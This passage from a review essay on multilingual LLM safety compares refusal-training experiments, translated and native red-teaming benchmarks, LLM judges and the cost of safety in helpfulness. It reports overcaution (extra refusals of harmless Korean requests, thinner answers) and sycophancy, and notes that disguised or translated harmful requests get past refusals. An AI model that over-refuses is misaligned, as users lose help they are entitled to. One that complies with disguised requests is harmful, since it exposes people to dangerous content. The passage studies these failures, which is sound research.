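SFT cut harmful answers by 56.6%, and SFT followed by DPO cut them by 54.7%. SFT accounts for the whole safety gain, and DPO mainly improved ordinary answers. The abstract reports "minimal degradation in general performance", which fits the win rates but not the loss of more than 6 points in translation. The team measured both safety reductions on English prompts translated into the other languages, so that the test was the same in every language.

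On the prompts written by native speakers, SFT followed by DPO reduced harmful answers in every language, by 79.0% in Arabic, 72.4% in Hindi and 32.1% in French. On the French local prompts, however, harmful answers increased. The preprint includes a sentence saying so, which the conference version omits.

To find out whether local harms need their own data, the team trained separate models on only one kind of harm. These are the results for SFT followed by DPO, with the reduction from the original model in brackets:

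| Harms in the training data | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% (−59.3%) | 12.2% (−66.2%) |
| Local only | 7.6% (−71.1%) | 8.0% (−77.8%) |
| Both | 10.6% (−59.7%) | 12.9% (−64.3%) |

Training on local harms alone reduced global harms by 77.8%, more than training on global harms did. With SFT alone, the order was the same but the gap was smaller (69.5% against 64.8%). Oddly, adding global examples to local ones made the DPO model worse, which Aakanksha and colleagues do not explain. They report no repeated training runs, so some of the difference may be chance. The 77.8% figure is still in the conference version's results but no longer in its list of main findings.

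The experiment provides evidence both for and against Kreutzer's case. Fifty local seed prompts per language were apparently enough to produce a large effect, which supports collecting such data. However, training on global harms alone removed 59% of harmful answers to local prompts. The second claim, that translated English data will not cover local harms, is therefore too strong if it means that such data does not help with them at all. But the global prompts came from native speakers, so the result does not show that translated English prompts would work as well.

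One reason to be careful with these numbers is that the seed prompts came from the same dataset as the test prompts. Aakanksha and colleagues say that the sample they gave to human judges was separate from the training data, but when they describe the main test set, they don't mention removing the seeds. If they didn't, about 11% of the test prompts in the six languages had close variants in the training data, as did about 17% of the local ones. An overlap of this size could not produce a reduction of more than half. Nor could it explain why local training worked so well on global prompts, because on those prompts it would have favoured the model trained on global harms.

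Second, GPT-4 both chose the preferred answers and judged the results. Native speakers who checked a sample found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did:

| Training | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to people |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.8% | 56.7% |
| SFT on preferred answers | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% |

According to the human ratings, SFT still cut harm by 55%, and SFT followed by DPO cut it by 46%. The improvement is therefore real, but almost a third of the final model's answers to these prompts were harmful. The human ratings do not separate local from global harms, so the comparison between the two relies only on GPT-4's ratings.

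### Refusal training in 2026

The 2024 experiments used models that are now old and small, and later work has tested the first claim more directly. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* used DPO to teach refusals in 12 European languages to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Before this training, both answered most harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after training, on average and in the worst language.

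| Training data | 8B, average | 8B, worst language | 70B, average | 70B, worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only (2,889 pairs) | 2.5 | 6.2 (Latvian) | 5.1 | 19.8 (Slovenian) |
| Six high-resource languages (17,334) | 3.2 | 5.7 (Lithuanian) | 2.9 | 11.1 (Slovenian) |
| All except English (31,779) | 2.1 | 5.3 (Latvian) | 2.0 | 8.3 (Polish) |
| All 12 languages (34,668) | 3.5 | 9.2 (Slovak) | 0.5 | 1.5 (Slovenian) |

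The paper concludes that English-only training is not enough. For the 70B model this looks right, especially in the worst-case scores, although the 12-language dataset was also 12 times as large, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data. For the 8B model, English-only training did better than training on all 12 languages, but the model then often stopped answering in the user's language. In German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, the share of answers in the right language dropped by nearly 40%, which serves users poorly even when the answer is a refusal that protects them from harmful content.

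The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with equal amounts of data. English transferred best. After training in English, 2.5% of answers across the 12 languages were harmful, compared with about 21% after training in Latvian. Even in Latvian, the model gave fewer harmful answers after training in English (6.2%) than after training in Latvian (8.1%). Transfer was stronger between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. A developer who can get data in only one language may therefore do best with English, which complicates the case against English-centred training. But all 12 languages are European, and even Latvian has far more resources than most African languages.

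In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in a middle group that included Arabic and Hindi, and 43.9% in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The worst result came from Qwen2.5 in Amharic, where it refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones.

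A model could fail in this way because it does not recognise the request as harmful, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. To distinguish these causes, Aziz and colleagues compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts in high-resource languages and derived a harmfulness score from the difference. They then used it to score prompts in the other languages. In most of these languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the level at which the models usually refuse.

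If this is right, a model already has much of what it needs to refuse in Amharic, and a modest amount of Amharic data might be enough to make use of it. That would fit the argument of Kreutzer and her co-authors better than full transfer or no transfer would. The finding comes from small open models, and the largest commercial ones may work differently. Aziz and colleagues also counted refusals, not harm. The Zulu results for Aya 101 suggest that a model that writes a language badly may neither refuse nor give useful help.

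They also tested classifiers built on these internal signals on IndoSafety, a benchmark of culturally grounded prompts in Indonesian languages. The best classifier for Gemma 2, a Google model, reached a balanced accuracy of 90%, where guessing would give 50%. One classifier for Llama 3.1 scored 56% without calibration on the new prompts and 71% after calibration with a single example. In Gemma, at least, culturally specific harms seem to produce much the same internal signal as general ones. This is consistent with the transfer between local and global harms in the Prism experiment.

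## Tests of models and the dispute over how to measure safety across languages

The training experiments relied heavily on translated prompts, small samples and GPT-4's grades, any of which can distort a comparison between languages. *Déjà Vu*, by Kreutzer and co-authors from Cohere and Google, tries methods from translation research on chatbot tests. Its experiments measure the general quality of answers, not safety, but safety tests have the same weaknesses.

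### Lessons from translation research

Translation researchers usually compare systems on 1,000 sentences or more, and since 2007 they have formally checked their automatic metrics against human judgments. Most of the chatbot benchmarks surveyed in *Déjà Vu* have fewer than 500 prompts per language, and most are translations from English.

To see how translation affects a test, the team took prompts that people had written in five languages and translated them into another language and back. GPT-4o then compared the answers of two small models, Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. The table shows Aya's share of wins minus Gemma's, in percentage points.

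| Prompts | Arabic | Turkish | Chinese | Average of five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 | 29 | −21 | 18 |
| Via Google Translate | 58 | 42 | −19 | 20 |
| Via Command A | 74 | 42 | −8 | 23 |
| Via NLLB, a dedicated translation model | 68 | 43 | 16 | 26 |
| Via Aya Expanse 32B | 84 | 40 | 20 | 32 |

All four translators increased Aya's average lead. Two of them put Aya ahead in Chinese, although Gemma's original lead there was within the margin of error. The team suspect that Aya handles translated prompts better because its training data included many of them. If so, a company that trains and tests on translations, as Cohere does, will overrate its own model. Google Translate moved the average by only 2 points, partly because a fall in Arabic and a rise in Turkish cancelled out.

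A second experiment compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 500 prompts in each of 23 languages. Aya's results ranged from trailing by 21 points in English to leading by 93 in Hebrew. A few prompts were enough to establish a difference in Hebrew, but 300 were not enough in Chinese. A benchmark with 200 prompts per language may therefore be large enough to show a difference between two models in one language but not in another.

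According to the appendix, the team had generated both models' outputs with a high degree of randomness, which hurt Qwen far more than Aya. In Japanese, Aya lost by 10 points with no randomness but won by 43 at the setting they used. The team discovered this afterwards and published the comparison, which supports their own advice that developers disclose such settings along with their prompts, outputs and scores.

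### Averages and worst cases

*Déjà Vu* also warns against ranking models by a plain average over languages. Yong and colleagues applied this to safety by adding each model's worst-case score to a table of published harmlessness scores for ten languages. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the table illustrates the method but doesn't measure the safety of current products.

| Model | Average harmlessness | Worst-case score | Worst language |
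|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.56 | 62.6 | Bengali |
| PaLM-2 | 82.17 | 70.1 | Japanese |
| Llama 2 | 77.53 | 63.5 | Hindi |
| Vicuna | 69.32 | 18.4 | Bengali |

ChatGPT has the best average, but PaLM-2 does best when models are compared by their weakest language. The survey calls Vicuna's average high, but it is the lowest of the four and doesn't show that Vicuna was almost unprotected in Bengali. Llama 2's average is not comparable with the others because it covers only eight languages and leaves out Arabic and Bengali. PaLM-2 did worst in Japanese, which has plenty of data, so developers can't assume that a model's weakest language is the one with the least data.

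Worst-case scores can mislead too, because the lowest of many noisy results tends to be too low. Suppose a model refuses exactly 90% of harmful prompts in each of 20 languages, and a tester tries 100 prompts per language. Chance alone will usually produce a worst-case score of about 84%. Testing more languages lowers the score further, which penalises thorough developers. Testers can fix this by reporting every language separately with its margin of error.

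Even a worst-case result covers only the languages that someone tested. Yong and colleagues point out that the report on Meta's Llama 3 gives red-teaming results for eight languages, while other developers have adapted the model to languages outside that list, such as Indonesian. They ask developers to warn users when a model has had no safety training in a language.

### Translated and native tests

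Some prompts lose their harm in translation because they rely on slang. In South-East Asia, "banana" is an insult for people of Asian descent who seem to have adopted Western ways, but a literal translation refers only to the fruit. Translated tests also reflect the concerns of the people who wrote the originals. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) found in *Global MMLU* that 28% of the questions in MMLU, a popular English test of general knowledge, require culture-specific knowledge. A Swahili translation of such a question partly tests the model's knowledge of another culture.

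The most detailed evidence on this comes from Korean. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a project of the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, tested 14 models on 1,235 requests about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive facilities. Native speakers translated the requests into Korean. For 670 requests, they also moved the scenario from the United States to Korea, which gave four versions of each request, one for every combination of language and setting.

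Graders scored each answer from 0 to 100 by checking it against a list of harmful details weighted by severity. Switching to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average, and switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. On requests with no local content, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean, the opposite of what the argument about English-centred safety predicts.

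The way the team wrote the prompts partly explains this. They had disguised the requests and refined the disguises against mostly American models, and the disguises probably worked less well in translation. When the team asked directly instead, the average difference in how often models complied shrank to 0.9 points. Closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 still complied 4.5 points less often in Korean on average, but the five open models from outside Korea complied 6.0 points more often. A translated attack can therefore make models look safer in a language than they are. Models also refused more harmless requests in Korean, in some cases about twice as many, so some of the apparent safety was overcaution.

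There is still a good case for translated tests. If an Amharic test and an English test contain different requests, a difference in scores may come from the requests. A translated test avoids this by using the same requests in both languages, and many languages have no native test. Localising the prompts may also matter less than its advocates expect. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) compared literal and localised prompts in four African languages in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They estimated the chance of a standard refusal at 1.05% for the literal prompts and 1.15% for the localised ones, but refusals were so rare that there was little room for a difference to appear.

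Better translation would strengthen the case, provided testers can tell translation errors from model failures. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, by Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, separates errors introduced by translation from faults already in the English original. Without that separation, a low score in Latvian could come from the translation, the original question or the model.

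*Déjà Vu* takes a middle position. It recommends prompts written in the language being tested over translated ones, but accepts translations if developers use the best available translation system, have people correct or adapt the results, and report their quality. Yong and colleagues also call for tests grounded in particular cultures. In practice this means using a corrected parallel test to compare languages and a local test to find harms that an English list leaves out. These tests measure different things, so a model that does well on one should still be given the other.

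### How far to trust an LLM judge

*Déjà Vu* tested four LLM judges on pairs of chatbot answers in 18 languages and compared their verdicts with votes from Chatbot Arena users. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.20 and 0.28, about the same as among Kreutzer's student translation raters in 2018. GPT-4o and Command A were each the best judge in six languages, GPT-4 Turbo in five and Aya Expanse 32B in one. The users are an imperfect standard, however, since they called between 27% and 43% of comparisons a tie, depending on the language.

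LLM judges do much better when the question is specific. Lee and colleagues asked whether an answer contained a particular harmful detail, yes or no. Two human annotators agreed with each other with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, and the best panel of three LLM judges agreed with them at 0.74. The panel's overall scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 for the original English prompts and 0.95 for prompts in Korean with a Korean setting, but only 0.75 for prompts merely translated into Korean. Translation apparently makes the test less natural and the answers harder to grade.

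Current models also handle Korean well. Oppong and colleagues decided against using LLM judges for their four African languages because they considered the judges unreliable in those languages. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues more broadly that most multilingual benchmarks measure safety only by whether a model refuses. These benchmarks miss cases where the model goes along with a user's dangerous assumption, and they can count broken grammar as a safety failure.

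### Whether the gap has closed

The belief that low-resource languages are much less safe rests partly on old results. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues cites a test of GPT-4, a model few people would choose today, in which harmful requests succeeded 79% of the time when translated into low-resource languages, against less than 15% in high-resource languages.

MultiJail, a 2023 test, found models less safe in low-resource languages. The strongest evidence that this has changed is in an appendix to the Korean study, for which Lee and colleagues repeated the test with 13 newer models and collected 81,900 answers in ten languages. On average, 24.5% of answers were unsafe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

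| Developer | Extra unsafe answers in low-resource languages (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: −0.2; o4-mini: −0.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: −0.3; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.0 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: +2.8; Gemma 2 9B: +0.7 |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | DeepSeek V3.2: −0.1; Qwen 3: −1.5; Kimi K2: −1.5 |
| Meta | Llama 4: −1.1; Llama 3.1 8B: +17.4 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3: +8.8 |
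| LG | EXAONE 3.5 7.8B: +9.4 |

On this test, the gap has practically disappeared for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to the appendix, the same is true of Google's, but the appendix's own figure for Gemini 3 Pro contradicts that. It also gives 2025 or 2026 as the release date of all 13 models, but Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which has the largest gap of all, came out in 2024.

The statistics are harder to accept. Lee and colleagues report that the overall gap of 2.3 points is not significant (p = 0.24). But the two groups contain about 57,000 answers, and a gap of that size would be highly significant in a chi-squared test that counted each answer separately. A more cautious test could account for the many answers that share a prompt or a model, but the appendix does not describe one. The appendix also marks Qwen 3's gap of −1.5 as significant and Llama 3.1's gap of +17.4 as not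 significant.

A model with a gap of zero is equally safe in both groups, but it may be unsafe in both. The comparison also averages results within each group, so a good result in Bengali could hide a failure in Javanese. The prompts have been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on them. Such training might explain why DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 show no gap here but complied more often in Korean when the same researchers asked their newer questions directly.

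### Four African languages

Oppong and colleagues found much worse results in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They translated an English set of harmful questions with Google Translate, then had native speakers correct the translations and write localised versions. They then tested small open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Most of their evidence concerns the models' internal activity. Like Aziz, Hanif and Koto, they compared harmful prompts with safe ones. The difference between the two averages in English, r_en, is the direction in which harmful content moves the model's internal state. They calculated the same difference for each African language, r_lang, and measured how much of the English shift it reproduced:

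retained share = 100 × (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en)

A share of 100% means that harmful prompts in another language move the model along the English direction as far as they do in English, and 0% means they do not move it along that direction at all. In the main results table, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language had a share below 10%, and several were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Native speakers who read the outputs also found Llama's refusals better in Swahili, which suggests that the measure has some connection to behaviour.

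These results are in tension with those of Aziz, Hanif and Koto, who found that harmful prompts in most low-resource languages still scored higher than harmless ones on a similar internal signal. A weak but consistent signal would fit both findings, but it would not explain the negative shares, where harmful prompts moved the model in the wrong direction. The studies used different prompts and derived their signals from different languages, and neither result rules out the other.

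The refusal figures of around 1% are the probability that a model produces a phrase from a list of standard refusals, so they miss refusals worded differently. The results table has no English row for comparison. Many outputs were too garbled to be either safe or dangerous. One model inserted Bible verses into its Twi answers, and several produced corrupted script in Amharic. But the native speakers also found a fluent Swahili answer from Mistral that complied with a harmful request, which poor language ability cannot explain.

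### Usefulness lost on harmless questions

Speakers may get less useful answers as well as unsafe ones. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured how much safety training reduces the usefulness of answers in each language. They compared four open models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with copies whose safety training they had largely undone. The prompts sounded sensitive but were harmless, and GPT-4o had translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The "safety cost" in a language is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5-mini rated the altered copy's answer as more helpful.

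Safety training reduced the helpfulness of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 more in other languages than in English, while the languages differed less in Llama 3.3. Many languages had both a larger loss of helpfulness and a smaller gain in safety. Outright refusals explained only part of the loss, because the safety-trained models also gave thinner and less practical answers. To check the judge, the team had one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese rate about 100 comparisons. Agreement was similar, with a kappa of 0.63 to 0.66, but nobody checked Thai, Arabic or Vietnamese.

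The abstract says that non-English users "consistently" lose more usefulness, but the Qwen3 results contradict this. The loss was 57.4% in English and averaged 47.9% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Yoon and colleagues explain that Qwen3's safety training hardly takes effect in those four languages, so their speakers keep more useful answers but get less protection. They then trained a smaller Qwen3 model with and without English safety data, and found a loss of 57.9% in English and an average of 41.6% in the same four languages. These results fit the idea that English safety training carries over only in part, and they support Kreutzer's first claim better than the abstract's.

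### Why the results differ

| Test | Models | Languages besides English | Origin of prompts | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, MultiJail | 13, mostly large | Nine, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese | Translated from English | Judge not named |
| Lee and colleagues, Korean | 14, mostly large | Korean | Translated and localised by native speakers | Three LLM judges, checked against people |
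| Oppong and colleagues | Small, open | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | Machine-translated, then corrected and localised by native speakers | Internal signals and refusal phrases |
| Yoon and colleagues | Four, medium to large, open | Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai | Translated by GPT-4o | GPT models, checked in three languages |

The choice of models probably explains most of the disagreement. The MultiJail replication used the same prompts and languages for every model, yet the gap ranged from −1.5 to +17.4 points. Two of the three largest gaps were in models with about 8 billion parameters, the size Oppong and colleagues tested. They note that developers do not specifically train open models this small for safety in African languages.

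The choice of languages may also matter, but the tests overlap too little to tell. Swahili, the only African language in the MultiJail replication, is also the one in which Oppong and colleagues found the strongest sign of transfer. Neither study tested the leading commercial models in Twi, Hausa or Amharic.

Whether speakers of low-resource languages still face more risk therefore depends heavily on which model they use. A Swahili speaker who uses GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 seems about as well protected as an English speaker, at least against the kinds of request in MultiJail. Someone who uses a service built on a small open model, perhaps because it is cheap or works offline, may have very little protection. None of these tests measured which models people use in each language, or what happens to people who receive unsafe answers.
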